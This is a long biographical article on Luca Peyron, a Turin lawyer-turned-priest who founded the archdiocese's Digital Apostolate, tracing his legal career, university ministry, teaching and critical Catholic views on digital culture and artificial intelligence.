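# Luca Peyron: lawyer, priest and founder of Turin's Digital Apostolate

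## How did an industrial property lawyer become a priest and university chaplain in Turin?

Luca Peyron is a Catholic priest of the Archdiocese of Turin, in north-western Italy, who writes and lectures on digital technology and faith. People who follow the Italian debate on artificial intelligence (AI) come across him in newspaper columns, at university events, and as the founder in 2019 of the Digital Apostolate, the archdiocese's service that studies how digital technology relates to faith and society. Before becoming a priest, he worked in industrial property law, which covers patents, trade marks and designs. He also ran the archdiocese's ministry to university students for most of a decade.

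### Trade marks and domain names

The fullest account of Peyron's early career is a short speaker's biography. The Ordine degli Ingegneri della Provincia di Torino, the professional body of Turin's engineers, printed it in *L'intelligenza artificiale, tra tecnologia e distopia* (2025), the programme of a seminar for its members. Speakers usually supply such notes themselves, so both the facts and the praise probably come from Peyron. He is from Turin. After his studies he qualified as an industrial property consultant at the Italian Patent and Trade Mark Office, and as a representative before the European Union office that registers trade marks and designs. The biography omits the dates of his degree and both qualifications, as well as the names of his university and any firms he worked for.

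Most of a consultant's work happens before anyone goes to court. When a company wants to sell under a new name, the consultant searches the registers for similar earlier marks, drafts the application, answers the office's objections, and later opposes competitors' applications for marks that are too similar. In Italy this is a regulated profession with its own examination, separate from the bar. A consultant can act for clients before the patent office, but only an *avvocato* can plead in court. Peyron's biography lists the consultant's titles but no admission to the bar. Scanni (2021), in *Will religion ever become obsolete?*, an interview for the online magazine Maize, describes him as a former industrial property lawyer. English has no better short term, though "trade mark consultant" may be closer to the daily work, since the EU office where he qualified has never granted patents.

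He specialised in conflicts between trade marks and domain names, a problem that hardly existed before the mid-1990s. Trade mark law often lets two businesses use the same name if they sell different things and customers will not confuse them. But only one party can hold a given domain name, and the registries gave them to whoever asked first. Companies therefore found that their names had already been registered by a namesake with an equally good claim, or by a speculator who hoped to sell them the address. Lawyers had to work out whether a domain name was a sort of trade mark, a sort of street address, or something new.

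Peyron advised Italy's National Research Council (CNR) on this conflict. The CNR, whose institute in Pisa runs the registry for addresses ending in .it, also made him one of its arbitrators for disputes between trade mark owners and domain holders. He was also a consultant to AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists. According to the engineers' programme, he was among the first to deal with the arrival of the internet and to define some of these conflicts in legal terms, but it cites no case or publication to support this. The dates are consistent with the claim, because he had left for the seminary by the end of 2001 and must have practised largely in the early years of the commercial web.

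How long he practised is uncertain, partly because the sources disagree about his age. Scanni gave his age as 47 in October 2021, which would mean he was born between October 1973 and October 1974. A press report of April 2024 gave it as 51, which would mean he was born in 1972 or early 1973. The engineers' biography gives no birth date. On either figure, he was between 26 and 29 when he entered the seminary. An Italian law degree then took at least four years, so few people held one before they were about 23. He could therefore have practised for perhaps six years at most after graduating, and possibly much less. Scanni calls the change a "belated calling", which is fair compared with men who enter at nineteen, but Peyron was not leaving a long career.

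Peyron does not explain in his interview with Scanni why he moved from law to the priesthood, and the engineers' biography gives no reason either. He does not say that his work on the early internet led him to the Church. "I studied law first and then theology," he told Scanni, then described his present job as fitting together the pieces of a mosaic consistent with both the Gospel and the reality of the time.

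### Seminary and ordination

A diocese is a territory and its Catholic community, led by a bishop; an archdiocese is led by an archbishop. A diocesan priest belongs to a diocese rather than to a religious order such as the Jesuits or Franciscans. He promises obedience to the bishop, who decides where he works. Training usually takes six years or a little more, with philosophy followed by theology, and includes periods of practical work in parishes. Peyron entered the seminary in 2001 and became a priest in 2007, so he seems to have followed the usual course.

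There is no public record of Peyron's appointments for the nine years after 2007, and the engineers' biography goes straight from his ordination to the posts he held in 2025. Turin's priests typically start new posts on 1 September, after an announcement in early summer. Nosiglia (2013), then the archbishop, set out that year's moves in a letter to the diocese. He greeted the newly ordained as assistant parish priests and congratulated four existing assistants who were about to get their own parishes, a step he called the natural outcome of a priest's life. Peyron presumably began as an assistant too.

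### The university office

In late 2016, Peyron signed an article in the Italian church journal *Vocazioni*, *Le "relazioni" tra desiderio e progetto* (Peyron, 2016), as director of Turin's diocesan office for ministry to university students and vice-director of the diocesan vocations centre, which helps young people work out whether they have a calling to the priesthood or religious life. The same year he published *Per una pastorale universitaria*, a book on university ministry. He must have taken over the university office earlier, but the starting date is missing.

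University ministry (*pastorale universitaria*) is the Church's pastoral work with university students and staff. It usually means Mass and confession close to where students live and study, talks and discussion groups, and a priest who has time to listen. "Chaplain" is a reasonable English word for someone who does this, but Peyron was also an official in the Curia, the offices through which an archbishop governs a diocese. The diocese's calendar for 2019–2020 (Diocesi di Torino, 2019) placed university ministry in an area for schools, universities and culture, together with the theological faculty and next to the offices for tourism and sport. A later decree in the Rivista Diocesana Torinese, the archdiocese's official journal, reorganised the Curia into four areas, each under a director whom the archbishop picks.

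The 2016 article is the best evidence of what Peyron thought the job was for. It is about discernment, which in Catholic usage means judging, through prayer and reason, what a person or community should do in a given situation. Here the question is what a young person should do with his or her life. Peyron argues that university, as both a place and a period of life, suits this kind of judgement unusually well, and that the Church had mostly failed to use it.

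A university brings a young adult into contact with many people and ideas at once. Peyron wanted the Church to have recognised places there for questions about the purpose of life, whether a chapel, a multi-faith room or the office of a student association. He also argued that the Church's own buildings had places for young people to pray and meet, but too few where they could think. He pointed to Don Bosco, the nineteenth-century Turin priest who put a classroom in his youth centre.

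Peyron based his argument about time on deadlines. He thought many young adults put off decisions about their future, but exams fall due, courses end, and nobody can remain a student for life, which few want to do anyway. He then sorted the reasons for choosing a course into four: a sense of vocation, the prospect of money and status, a parent's line of work, and chance. He wrote that students who choose from vocation are almost always calmer about the choice and more likely to stay with it. This is plausible, but he offers no figures for it. He cites a sociological study to show that real choices are messier than the four types, which if anything weakens his claim.

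The most original passage is about oral exams, which are routine in Italian universities. A student gives up a little sovereignty by accepting someone else's right to ask questions and judge the answers. Yet the professor has no power of life and death, and the student may decline to answer, walk out, or try again another day. Peyron saw this as a rehearsal for standing before God, where trust has to replace pride in one's independence. He added that the two situations are out of all proportion and called every such comparison a stammer. That caution is needed, because the comparison may well help a student who already suspects that God is calling, but will teach other students only how to face examiners.

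Peyron also wrote that no branch of knowledge may claim to be absolute or override the others, and that theology and religion have a "regulative" effect on university life because they give each branch its proper place. Many physicists and engineers would accept the first part, but a chaplain among scientists could expect an argument over the second. It gives theology authority over the place of other fields, and in that passage Peyron does not explain who would check that authority.

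The practical proposal matters more to his later path than the theology. He wanted a ministry that worked in university buildings, with students, and with the university's own methods and tools. Such a ministry would have a priest spend part of his week in seminars and on joint projects, and in Turin many of the people there are engineers.

The bishops of Piedmont, the region around Turin, also made him their delegate for university ministry. Nexa's *Luca Peyron*, an undated profile on a research centre's website, lists him as director of the regional ministry. The most recent book it mentions is from 2019, so he probably held that post by about 2020. In early 2025 the engineers' programme still listed his Turin and Piedmont jobs as current, along with a seat on the Italian bishops' national advisory body for education and universities.

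### Among engineers

Peyron became a faculty fellow at the Nexa Center for Internet & Society, part of the Politecnico di Torino, the city's technical university. Lawyers and computer scientists study the internet together there, so his legal background suited the centre. Its profile describes him as a "jurist and theologian", which seems to fit a remark he had made in the 2016 article, that people remain doctors, architects or nurses for life and are proud of it.

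The centre's public mailing list records some small contributions from Peyron. In January 2022 he shared a paper on the governance of AI from an Oxford University group, and on another occasion he forwarded the first issue of a new journal on the effects and risks of AI. He signed both messages as director of the university ministry office, with its address and telephone number, so he evidently regarded reading about AI alongside computer scientists as part of the chaplain's job. By then it was also part of his formal duties, because the decree of November 2019 in the Rivista Diocesana Torinese (2019) had placed the new Digital Apostolate inside his office and under its director.

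His most visible work with the Politecnico was Spei Satelles, a satellite about the size of a shoebox, which a SpaceX Falcon 9 launched from Vandenberg in California on 12 June 2023. Berlucchi's *Marveling at the time of Artificial Intelligence* describes how the project came together. Students at the Politecnico built the satellite and the Italian Space Agency operated it. It carried a "nanobook", a miniaturised book made by the CNR, the council for which Peyron had once arbitrated domain disputes. The book held the words Pope Francis spoke when he prayed in St Peter's Square on 27 March 2020, during the first wave of the pandemic, and reflections that grew out of that evening. An earlier paper copy had gone into the seed vault on Svalbard.

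The engineers' programme credits Peyron with responsibility for the cultural and pastoral side of the mission, on behalf of the Vatican's department for communication, but he did not do the engineering. The programme describes the project as the first space mission in the history of the Catholic Church. Speaking later at a festival in Milan, he focused on the builders, who were in their twenties and worked with their professors and experienced professionals. He argued that if the "analogue" generations could pass on a passion for life to those born digital, the digital world would go on protecting life. The project closely matches the 2016 plan, in that the students encountered a religious text through a technical problem they had to solve. Berlucchi's account does not cover what they thought of the text or how many of them Peyron came to know.

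He left the Turin office on 1 September 2025. Sister Francesca Vinciarelli took over the ministry to students, and the archbishop asked Peyron to concentrate on AI, according to a July announcement by Giraudo (2025), the auxiliary bishop who runs the Curia. Giraudo did not mention the regional post.

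## What is the Digital Apostolate, and what has become of it?

The Digital Apostolate began as a small unit inside the university ministry office, which Peyron already ran. Archbishop Cesare Nosiglia created it by a decree of 4 November 2019, which the Rivista Diocesana Torinese printed that December. "Apostolate" is the Catholic word for organised work in the service of the faith, often in a particular setting such as a port, a prison or, in this case, digital technology.

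Nosiglia justified the decree with two passages from the final document of the 2018 synod on young people, a meeting of bishops in Rome. In one, the bishops called the digital environment a challenge for the Church on several levels, and wanted the Church to understand its effects on human beings and ethics as well as use it for preaching. In the other, they hoped the Church would set up offices for digital culture and evangelisation "at the appropriate levels", with young people as indispensable contributors. Nosiglia followed this closely. Without naming Peyron, his decree put whoever directed the university office in charge of the Digital Apostolate. It let the director choose a team but required a fair proportion of young members.

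Nosiglia gave the service four tasks. It was to study digital culture continuously, in dialogue with society and especially with universities. It was also to help the diocese's other ministries take digital change into account in their planning, help Catholic communities judge digital culture in the light of the Gospel, and organise meetings and promote publications for both the Church and the city. The tasks did not include running websites or social media accounts.

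Peyron stressed that omission when Dotti (2021) interviewed him for the Italian magazine Vita. He said that religious blogs, parish websites and social media newsletters are ordinary pastoral work that happens to use digital tools, whereas the Digital Apostolate was there to think about the digital transformation itself, including AI, online platforms and blockchain. It considered how the transformation affects faith and life in a church community, and what the Church could contribute to everyone else's understanding of the change.

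When Scanni asked what the service did and what its motto, "Sharing codes of salvation", meant, Peyron spoke in general terms of helping the Church to be a seed of unity and hope amid technological change. He was more concrete about the team, which he described as academics, professionals and graduate students who each brought their own expertise. Later in the interview, he said that digital culture had plundered religious language: people "save" a file, "share" content and "evangelize" a market. This may explain the motto better, since it seems to reclaim some of those words for religious use.

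### A Turin service or a Vatican one?

The decree shows that the archbishop of Turin created the service within his own Curia. The standfirst above Scanni's interview says instead that the Vatican appointed Peyron to give the Catholic Church a new position on the web, but Scanni's own text says that Peyron founded a service of the Archdiocese of Turin. The magazine's contributor page, Maize's *Don Luca Peyron*, also assigns the service to the archdiocese. When Baviera (2021) interviewed Peyron for the Catholic news agency SIR, he described the service as something Peyron had founded on the archbishop's mandate, and Peyron let the description stand. This is probably the fairest description, since Peyron may well have had the idea, but only the archbishop could make it a diocesan service.

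The standfirst's mistake is understandable, because Peyron often mentions the pope when he tells the story. He told Dotti that the service grew out of a challenge from the bishops at the synod and then from Pope Francis. In a 2023 speech about the Spei Satelles satellite, Peyron attributed the sentence about a challenge on several levels to *Christus Vivit*, the pope's letter to young people. Nosiglia had cited that sentence from the synod's final document. Dotti also attributed it to Francis. An editor who had heard that the pope wanted such work, and that a priest in Turin was doing it, could have concluded that the pope had appointed him.

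Peyron later worked with the Vatican. In the satellite speech he thanked Paolo Ruffini and Monsignor Ruiz, of its communication department, for letting the service take part. In May 2023, when the Holy See published a document on social media, Peyron (2023), in *Il vaticano ed i social media*, told the Nexa mailing list that the Digital Apostolate had made a "very small contribution" to it. Both came well after the Maize interview of October 2021, so neither can explain the standfirst. In both cases, a diocesan service was helping a Vatican department rather than working for it.

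Nexa calls the Digital Apostolate "one of the first global services of the Catholic Church" to deal with the digital world and faith, but names no other services for comparison. "Global" is an odd word for a unit of one diocese, and may be a clumsy translation of "among the first in the world".

The dates give some support to the claim that Turin's service was "one of the first". The synod ended in late October 2018, and Turin had its service just over a year later. The bishops would hardly have asked for such offices if most dioceses already had them. But the claim depends on what counts as such a service. Church communications offices had been dealing with the internet for years, and Peyron told Scanni that the Church had never stopped concerning itself with technology. The claim is plausible if it covers only diocesan bodies that study digital culture, as opposed to publishing online,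 but anything stronger would need a survey of other dioceses.

### The pandemic

The service was four months old when Italy went into lockdown. Churches stopped holding public Masses, and parishes turned to live video. Peyron told Dotti that the Church had made massive use of social media without thinking about it, and he coined a word for the result, meaning roughly "an epidemic of liturgy". Catholics believe Christ is really present in the consecrated bread and wine, which nobody can receive through a screen. Peyron complained that in three months the faithful had lost that presence and gone to Facebook.

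Peyron argued that streaming a Mass changes more than the means of delivery, because technology is "performative", meaning that it changes people while they use it. Someone who watches Mass alone on a phone is doing something different from someone who attends, even if every word is the same. He wanted churches to pause and think before using the internet, as he said the pope had asked, but he did not conclude that they should give it up.

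Speaking with Baviera a few days later, Peyron compared the pandemic to a time machine that had carried society ten years forward, and expected life afterwards to settle somewhere between that point and where it had been before. He also saw the pandemic as a stress test of what machines could do and of their power over people. He thought the lack of wisdom about how to live in a digital environment was a deeper problem than the one public debate focused on in those months, families without a computer or a connection, and that handing out devices would not solve it. His remedy was for people to meet in person again, because he thought they develop a sense of the common good only that way. This was a surprising recommendation from the head of a digital service, and an awkward one in February 2021, when Italy still restricted meetings.

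Lockdown also seems to have brought the service more work. Peyron told Baviera that in recent months it had begun collaborating with very different and distant fields, and told Dotti that all sorts of organisations were inviting his team to speak. He also noticed a small change of mind inside the Church, where people had long treated the internet as a matter for the communications office, but he reported perplexity among both Catholics and outsiders. This is all his own account, and he gave neither interviewer any figures. Brazil's Instituto Humanitas Unisinos published both interviews in Portuguese within about a month, which is some outside evidence of interest.

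### What the service has done

The first project Peyron described in any detail was Rerum Futura, a discussion group within the Digital Apostolate that brought together young Catholics, Jews and Muslims. The Latin name, roughly "things to come", recalls *Rerum Novarum*, the 1891 encyclical in which Pope Leo XIII responded to industrial labour. In his interview with Baviera, Peyron said the group's members wanted to understand how a technology works and what it means for humanity, and to bring that understanding into the Church and share the Church's thinking outside it. The group was running by February 2021, but Peyron did not say how many people belonged to it or what they had concluded.

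The service also worked to involve the public in the Spei Satelles satellite mission. Anyone could have their name stored in the satellite's memory by registering on the mission's website and promising to perform an act of fraternity on Earth. Students at a Salesian university institute in Venice designed the logo and part of the website. Peyron said they had revised it a thousand times at the organisers' request, in the evenings and at weekends. He presented the project as "service learning", a teaching method in which students learn professional skills by doing something useful for a community.

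In the same speech, he acknowledged that the satellite carried a legible book that nobody would ever read. For Peyron that was the point, because the satellite communicated simply by existing. A sceptic could answer that an unread book and a list of names in orbit do little for anyone on the ground. The promises were the practical part, but Peyron described no way of checking whether people kept them.

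The conference on the Church and digital communication, held at Turin's theological faculty on 1 February 2025, was closer to ordinary diocesan business. In his talk, the auxiliary bishop Alessandro Giraudo (2025) quoted a passage on how the web lets anyone report what they see, and on the responsibility this brings. *La comunicazione istituzionale delle diocesi italiane* (Neri and Reale, 2025) covered diocesan websites, new tools for teaching the faith, WhatsApp and Telegram, and free online resources. Giampiero Neri advises an Italian association for Catholic websites, and Lara Reale is webmaster for the dioceses of Turin and Susa, which share a bishop.

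Peyron's own talk, *Comunicazione della Chiesa al tempo dell'Intelligenza Artificiale*, had almost nothing practical in it. He showed slides with single words on them, such as "anxiety", "trust" and "benevolence", and closed by asking the audience whether they wanted another world or wanted something else for this one. Neri and Reale were talking about pastoral work with digital tools, while Peyron was doing digital apostolate, according to the distinction he had drawn for Dotti. A parish secretary would probably have found the session on WhatsApp more useful. The Digital Apostolate was evidently active under its own name that winter, because Peyron's first slide carried its motto and his last gave its web address.

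### Two reorganisations

By then the service had moved within the Curia. In February 2022 the diocese announced that Roberto Repole would succeed Nosiglia, who stayed on as caretaker until Repole could take office (Arcidiocesi di Torino, *Nomina di mons. Nosiglia Amministratore Apostolico*, 2022). Repole restructured the Curia on 1 September 2023. His decrees, in the Rivista Diocesana Torinese (2023), took the Digital Apostolate out of university ministry and placed it directly under the moderator, the official who runs the Curia from day to day. It was grouped there with the computer department and the general services, which was an odd place for a body meant to think about how technology affects people.

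Little changed in practice. Repole put Peyron in charge of both university ministry and the Digital Apostolate, with Ivan Andreis as his assistant in both. The academics and graduate students Peyron had described to Scanni do not appear on the staff list, so they were presumably volunteers. Legally, however, the two jobs were now separate, so a new head of university ministry would no longer inherit the Digital Apostolate. Repole made the appointments for five years, to 31 August 2028.

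The change of 2025 came less than halfway through that term. Giraudo (2025) announced it in the weekly La Voce e il Tempo on 13 July, in an article on appointments across the Curia. Sister Francesca Vinciarelli, of the Discepole del Vangelo community, succeeded Peyron in university ministry on 1 September and was also to join the team coordinating youth ministry. Giraudo wrote that Peyron's new focus on AI followed from her appointment, and that the archbishop also wanted him to continue the dialogue with universities in technical and scientific fields. The stated purpose was to use the expertise Peyron had acquired in recent years on a subject that was a growing challenge for the Church.

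Peyron would do this within a wider ministry of culture, which Repole asked Don Alberto Piola to coordinate. Don Gian Luca Carrega, responsible for culture since 2023, took on the literary side of the universities, while Peyron had the scientific side. Don Ferruccio Ceragioli joined as head of the theological faculty, and Don Roberto Gottardo as president of the diocesan commission for the Shroud, the linen cloth in Turin that many Catholics venerate as the burial cloth of Jesus.

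Formally, Peyron lost an office and came under a coordinator, but he also gained a recognised field of his own, which few diocesan priests have. Carrega's remit narrowed in much the same way, so the changes look more like a general division of labour than a judgement on Peyron. As chaplain, though, he had tried to combine the pastoral care of students with intellectual conversation with their professors. The changes moved the pastoral care towards youth ministry and the conversation to culture.

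Giraudo does not mention the Digital Apostolate in his article, though he can hardly have forgotten it. He had countersigned its founding decree as chancellor in 2019, and as moderator of the Curia he was the service's direct superior. He may have seen no need to mention a post that was staying with the same person, or he may equally have assumed that the new ministry of culture would absorb the service's work.

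The titles used since then point towards the second explanation. At the end of 2025, AgenSIR's *Three years since ChatGPT* introduced Peyron as head of the archdiocese's "Pastoral Ministry for Technological and Scientific Culture". That fits the job Giraudo had described, though he had not used the title. Repole, who gave Peyron the new assignment, was still archbishop in June 2026 and by then a cardinal, according to AgenSIR's *Diocesi* (2026).

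Peyron has continued to speak in public. He was due to address a meeting on AI for the Catholic doctors' association in Saluzzo, a town and diocese south of Turin, on 11 June 2026, according to Targatocn.it's *A Saluzzo un dialogo aperto sull'intelligenza artificiale e l'impatto sull'uomo* (2026). Targatocn.it's *Sconfinato* (2026) billed him as a theologian and expert in digital culture for an evening event in nearby Moretta that September.

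It is therefore uncertain whether the Digital Apostolate still exists under its old name in 2026. An archbishop created it by decree, so a newspaper article does not change its official status, and Peyron's appointment to run it lasts until August 2028 unless Repole has since changed it. But Peyron's current title describes much the same work without using the name. Most likely, he still does what the Digital Apostolate was set up to do, now as part of Piola's ministry of culture, and the old name has fallen out of use or soon will.

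## Where has he taught, and how did he come to write about artificial intelligence?

Peyron's diocesan titles have changed several times, but his university teaching has stayed much the same since at least 2019. Nexa Center's *69° Nexa Lunch Seminar* (2019), the notice of a talk he gave that May, gives the clearest list of his courses. He was then teaching the theology of innovation at the Università Cattolica del Sacro Cuore in Milan and the theology of education at the Istituto Universitario Salesiano in Turin. He also ran a workshop on the spirituality of innovation in the University of Turin's management department. The notice gives no starting dates, and in 2021 Peyron told Dotti only that he had been dealing with these subjects for a long time.

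### Courses and appointments

Peyron is most likely a contract lecturer, though English-language profiles make his posts sound grander. Nexa calls him "Professor of Theology" at both the Cattolica and the Salesian institute, and Berlucchi gives him the same title at the Cattolica. But Italians call almost anyone who teaches a university course *professore*, including people on one-year contracts, and neither profile gives him a rank such as full or associate professor. The 2019 notice lists his qualifications as a law degree and a licence in pastoral theology, a church degree one step below the doctorate that a permanent chair in theology normally requires. SIR's *Leo XIV to the Italian Bishops*, an interview from the summer of 2025, says simply that he "lectures" in Milan and Turin.

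Peyron was still at the Cattolica in 2025, when he put his university e-mail address on the last slide of a talk (Peyron, 2025). Undergraduates there take theology courses whatever their degree, so most of his students are probably not preparing for church work. The Salesian institute belongs to the religious order that Don Bosco founded and mainly trains psychologists and educators. The institute is missing from SIR's note on his career, so he may have stopped teaching there.

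The workshop is unusual because the University of Turin is a state university and the department teaches business. Peyron told Dotti that he taught theology there, which is a loose description of a *laboratorio*, normally a short, practical course. Its subject later became the spirituality of "emerging technologies", the name both Nexa and Maize use.

Peyron is a faculty fellow at the Nexa Center, a research centre affiliation that does not make him a professor at the Politecnico. In May 2019 he was the guest speaker at one of the centre's public meetings, where the directors, staff and fellows discuss the subject with the guest. The notice for the meeting introduced him by his affiliations with the archdiocese and the Cattolica, so he probably became a fellow later.

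He also advises the Cattolica's Humane Technology Lab (HTLab), where the psychologist Giuseppe Riva and his colleagues study how people experience technology. Università Cattolica's *Nostalgia di Futuro Award 2023 NewsMedia4Good section to Don Luca Peyron* (2023) describes him as a member of the lab's scientific council, while *Robots?*, an April 2024 interview, calls him an "advisor". These are probably two names for one role. Towards the end of its first year, the lab joined CLAIRE, a network of 435 European AI laboratories and institutions, and the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a set of principles that a Vatican academy launched in 2020, according to Università Cattolica's *HTLab joins CLAIRE and the Rome Call for AI Ethics*. It is hard to tell whether the lab drew Peyron towards AI or wanted him because he was already speaking about it, without knowing when he joined.

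### *Incarnazione digitale*

Peyron set out his thinking on technology in *Incarnazione digitale. Custodire l'umano nell'infosfera* ("Digital incarnation: safeguarding the human in the infosphere"), which Elledici published in 2019. His seminar at Nexa on 22 May that year had the same title. "Infosphere" means the environment of information in which people now live, online and offline. The seminar's reading list included *La quarta rivoluzione* by Luciano Floridi, the philosopher who did most to spread the term. Peyron liked the term because it let him express a very complicated reality in a single concept.

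The title refers to the Christian belief that God became human in Jesus, at one time and in one place, not to God entering a machine or people uploading themselves. Peyron told Dotti that Christians in every age must therefore ask how people live and believe, because people can really meet Christ only within that experience. Information now surrounds people and increasingly shapes their attitude to life, so the Church has to understand it. Otherwise, he said, the Church risks preaching to a human being who no longer exists.

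This is a good reason for a priest to study digital life, but it would apply equally to the railways, and it doesn't explain what he thinks about computers. His thinking about them draws on a second idea, "computational conformism". Peyron (2021) summarised it in *Vita umana, lavoro e sviluppo tecnologico*, a chapter for a book on religion and sustainable development, and referred readers to *Incarnazione digitale* for the full version.

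A machine works best when its parts fit together, and the more alike they are, the better they fit. Peyron argues that digital culture has adopted this requirement, so that people, firms and institutions have to make themselves uniform before they can use digital systems or benefit from them. He says this flattens differences and, in the end, the capacity to create. He found the same worry in the French historian Jacques Ellul, who wrote that technological society tries to set standards for everything, including schooling, fitness for work, and language, which computers handle better once it is standardised.

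Anyone who has tried to fit an unusual surname or an irregular career into an online form will recognise what he means. But standards also protect differences. Because computers on the internet follow common protocols, speakers of a small language such as Piedmontese can share poems and keep the language going even when they live far apart. Peyron relies on Ellul and Pope Francis here and offers no measurements of whether digital societies have become more uniform.

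His remedy is generosity. He calls it "non-computable", meaning that it always goes beyond what numbers can define or a plan can foresee. (Computer scientists use the word differently, for problems that no algorithm can solve.) He had already written a book on the subject, *Elogio della generosità* ("In praise of generosity"), with Ivan Andreis, later his assistant in the diocese. The Nexa notice dates it to 2018 and Peyron's own footnote to 2019. He prefers "generosity" to "love" because people have used "love" so much that they now have to strengthen it with adjectives such as "true" or "pure".

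The 2021 chapter also sets out a general view of technology. Determinists think that technology develops by its own logic and forces society to adapt. Constructivists reply that society chooses among workable designs. Peyron illustrates this with the philosopher Andrew Feenberg's example of the bicycle, in which people chose the model with equal wheels over the faster one with unequal wheels because they preferred stability. Peyron wants a Catholic position that draws on both views and treats technology as an expression of human freedom and responsibility. He adds that societies rarely give up a technology once they have adopted it, so they need a real choice beforehand. It is not obvious how people could have known enough about, say, messaging platforms to make that choice in advance.

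Judging by Peyron's own summaries, very little of this was about AI. The seminar notice announced a discussion of the digital revolution, relations between generations, and what theology could contribute, but did not mention AI. When Peyron described the book to Dotti, he again spoke of the infosphere. The book may well discuss AI, but he did not present AI as its subject.

### AI before ChatGPT

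In his interview with Dotti, Peyron traced his writing about digital culture mostly to his university work and to Pope Francis. He said that in *Incarnazione digitale* he had tried to put his teaching into writing. He also said that Turin had redesigned its university ministry after a 2015 speech in Florence, in which Francis said that the world had changed and, as Peyron recalled it, asked students and universities to think about the change together. Peyron did not mention his years as a trade mark consultant, though his legal work on domain names must have made the internet familiar to him.

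The account also doesn't explain why he moved to AI in particular. The earliest sign of that move is his part in Turin's campaign to host a national centre for AI. Dotti credited him in February 2021 with a leading role, and the citation for his 2023 award calls his role "decisive". It is unclear from either source whether he wrote the proposal, persuaded politicians or brought the right people together, and award citations often exaggerate. Still, he was publicly involved in AI almost two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022.

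Artificial intelligence was not yet Peyron's main theme in October 2021, when he told Scanni in an interview that the Church's internal dilemmas were how to convey the Gospel in the infosphere, how to protect the poor, and how to pray "in the liquidity of bytes". The following April, he sent the Nexa mailing list a message titled *AI Readiness Index (AIRI)* (Peyron, 2022), which linked to an article on how to judge a company's adoption of AI and received no replies. In it he asked "Tool or deception?" and added that he still believed business could do a great deal to shape the wider culture on these matters, for good or ill, much as one would expect from someone who taught in a management department.

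He took part in "The Church listens to you" at some point in these years, though the date is uncertain. The project arose because Pope Francis wanted the synod of 2021 to 2024, a worldwide consultation of Catholics followed by meetings in Rome, to reach people online too. *Robots?* names Peyron among those involved but does not say what he did. The project involved listening to people online, so it continued his interest in digital culture, but we can learn little from it about his interest in AI.

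### After ChatGPT

On 13 December 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared, Peyron received the Nostalgia di Futuro award in the NewsMedia4Good section. Osservatorio TuttiMedia, an Italian media association, gives the award in memory of its founder, Giovanni Giovannini, a newspaperman from Turin's La Stampa who led the Italian newspaper publishers' federation. That year's theme was "From Internet to generative AI", according to Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *Da Internet all'Intelligenza Artificiale Generativa* (2023). Università Cattolica reported that the reasons for Peyron's award included his constant work explaining AI to the public, with an approach both critical and constructive, and his help in bringing the AI centre to Turin.

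In spring 2024 Peyron was due to speak at Turin's technology biennial and at the archdiocese of Milan's course on AI and pastoral communication. He also wrote the preface to another writer's book, *I vangeli narrano il digitale* ("The Gospels narrate the digital", 2024), which relates episodes such as the Good Samaritan to digital life and has a chapter on doubting Thomas and the touch screen.

The titles of Peyron's talks changed faster than their content. At the Milan festival where he spoke about the Spei Satelles satellite, he appeared with Riva under the heading "Marveling at the time of Artificial Intelligence", but according to Berlucchi, Riva was the one who talked about ChatGPT. Peyron's other example was a football video game that he wished would stop and send the child outside to play. In slides he showed in February 2025, he said that AI needs beings who are human, but he also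 called the "digital condition" a sign of the times. He had used the term "digital condition" with Dotti four years earlier, adapting the Second Vatican Council's "human condition".

Peyron's call for "prophecy" about AI, which he made to SIR after Pope Leo XIV addressed the Italian bishops on 17 June 2025, also continues an earlier idea. In the 2021 chapter, he had explained that prophecy, unlike futurology, means looking at the present deeply enough to bring about a future worth wanting. He was then writing about the pandemic, and feared that people who had learned to be afraid of one another would go on meeting through screens.

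Peyron's concern about ease of use does seem new. In the 2019 argument, people have to adapt themselves to the machine. ChatGPT accepts ordinary, untidy language, so its users need to adapt much less, at least when entering a request. Three years after its release, Peyron told AgenSIR that this ease was the danger, because people overlook the limits of a tool that looks simple and hand over to it skills they do not have themselves. He called ChatGPT, together with Covid, a turning point for society. He did not say that it had redirected his own work, but the dates make that likely. In 2025 the archbishop officially had him concentrate on AI.

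It is unclear whether Peyron has published a book of his own since *Incarnazione digitale*. Dotti mentioned that book when introducing him in 2021, and SIR's short biographical note of 2025 names none of his books. "Sconfinato", which means "boundless" or "having crossed a border", could be the title of a later one. He used it on 28 June 2025 for a talk at Vezzolano, a medieval church in the hills of Piedmont, in a series on sunlight and the stars in Romanesque buildings. Visit LMR's *Luce luna e sole* (2025) gives the subtitle as a journey from Scripture to the modern dialogue between science and faith. He used the title again on 24 September 2026 for an evening in Moretta, which Targatocn.it announced as an event about humanity, faith and AI. Neither notice mentions a book. He may simply like the title, though speakers who reuse a title like this often do have a book to go with it.

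## What does he say about artificial intelligence, and how well do the arguments hold?

Peyron has given most of his opinions on AI in interviews, where he answers each question in a few sentences and gives little evidence. He therefore leaves out some steps of his arguments. Other Catholic writers, several of them in Turin, have set out similar arguments more fully.

### Machines without rights

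In the spring 2024 interview *Robots?*, Peyron was asked whether people would one day speak of robot-persons or the dignity of robots, and he replied, "Absolutely not." He said a machine is an object that feels no emotions and has no self-awareness, though it can imitate some human functions. Machines may come to resemble people in appearance, he said, but the difference in what they are is "unbridgeable". The interview is available as an English repost on a blog named after his book *Incarnazione digitale*. The blog links to an original without saying who published it, so some of the wording may be a translator's.

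He is right that a robot's appearance is no evidence of feeling, since designers give robots friendly faces because customers like them. But if behaviour cannot show that a machine feels, it cannot rule feeling out either. Peyron needs to explain what feeling requires and why no machine could have it, and he did not. An article in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica attempts such an explanation, arguing that generative AI cannot in principle be intelligent as people are, because machines will never be self-conscious. The article also calls it naive to look for the difference in humour, imagination or emotions. If that is right, Peyron's point about emotions is the weaker of his two reasons.

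Peyron's confidence has a long tradition behind it. Corbini (2024), in *Uomo e tecnica*, describes how medieval thinkers such as John Scotus Eriugena and Robert Grosseteste put human beings at the centre of creation, with all natural things existing for their sake. In the same issue of Turin's theological journal, Alberto Piola, who now coordinates the ministry of culture in which Peyron works, calls AI a tool that people make to serve human life and dignity. If machines are tools by definition, it is hard to see what evidence could count against calling AI a tool.

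Others treat the question as open. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in 2026 that it was highly uncertain whether they have moral status, meaning whether their interests matter in their own right. This is not a claim that they feel anything, but "absolutely not" needs more support than the weakness of the opposing case. Peyron does follow the discussion. Two months after the interview, he sent the Nexa mailing list a Vox article on AI and consciousness, with no comment beyond wishing everyone a good read (Peyron, 2024).

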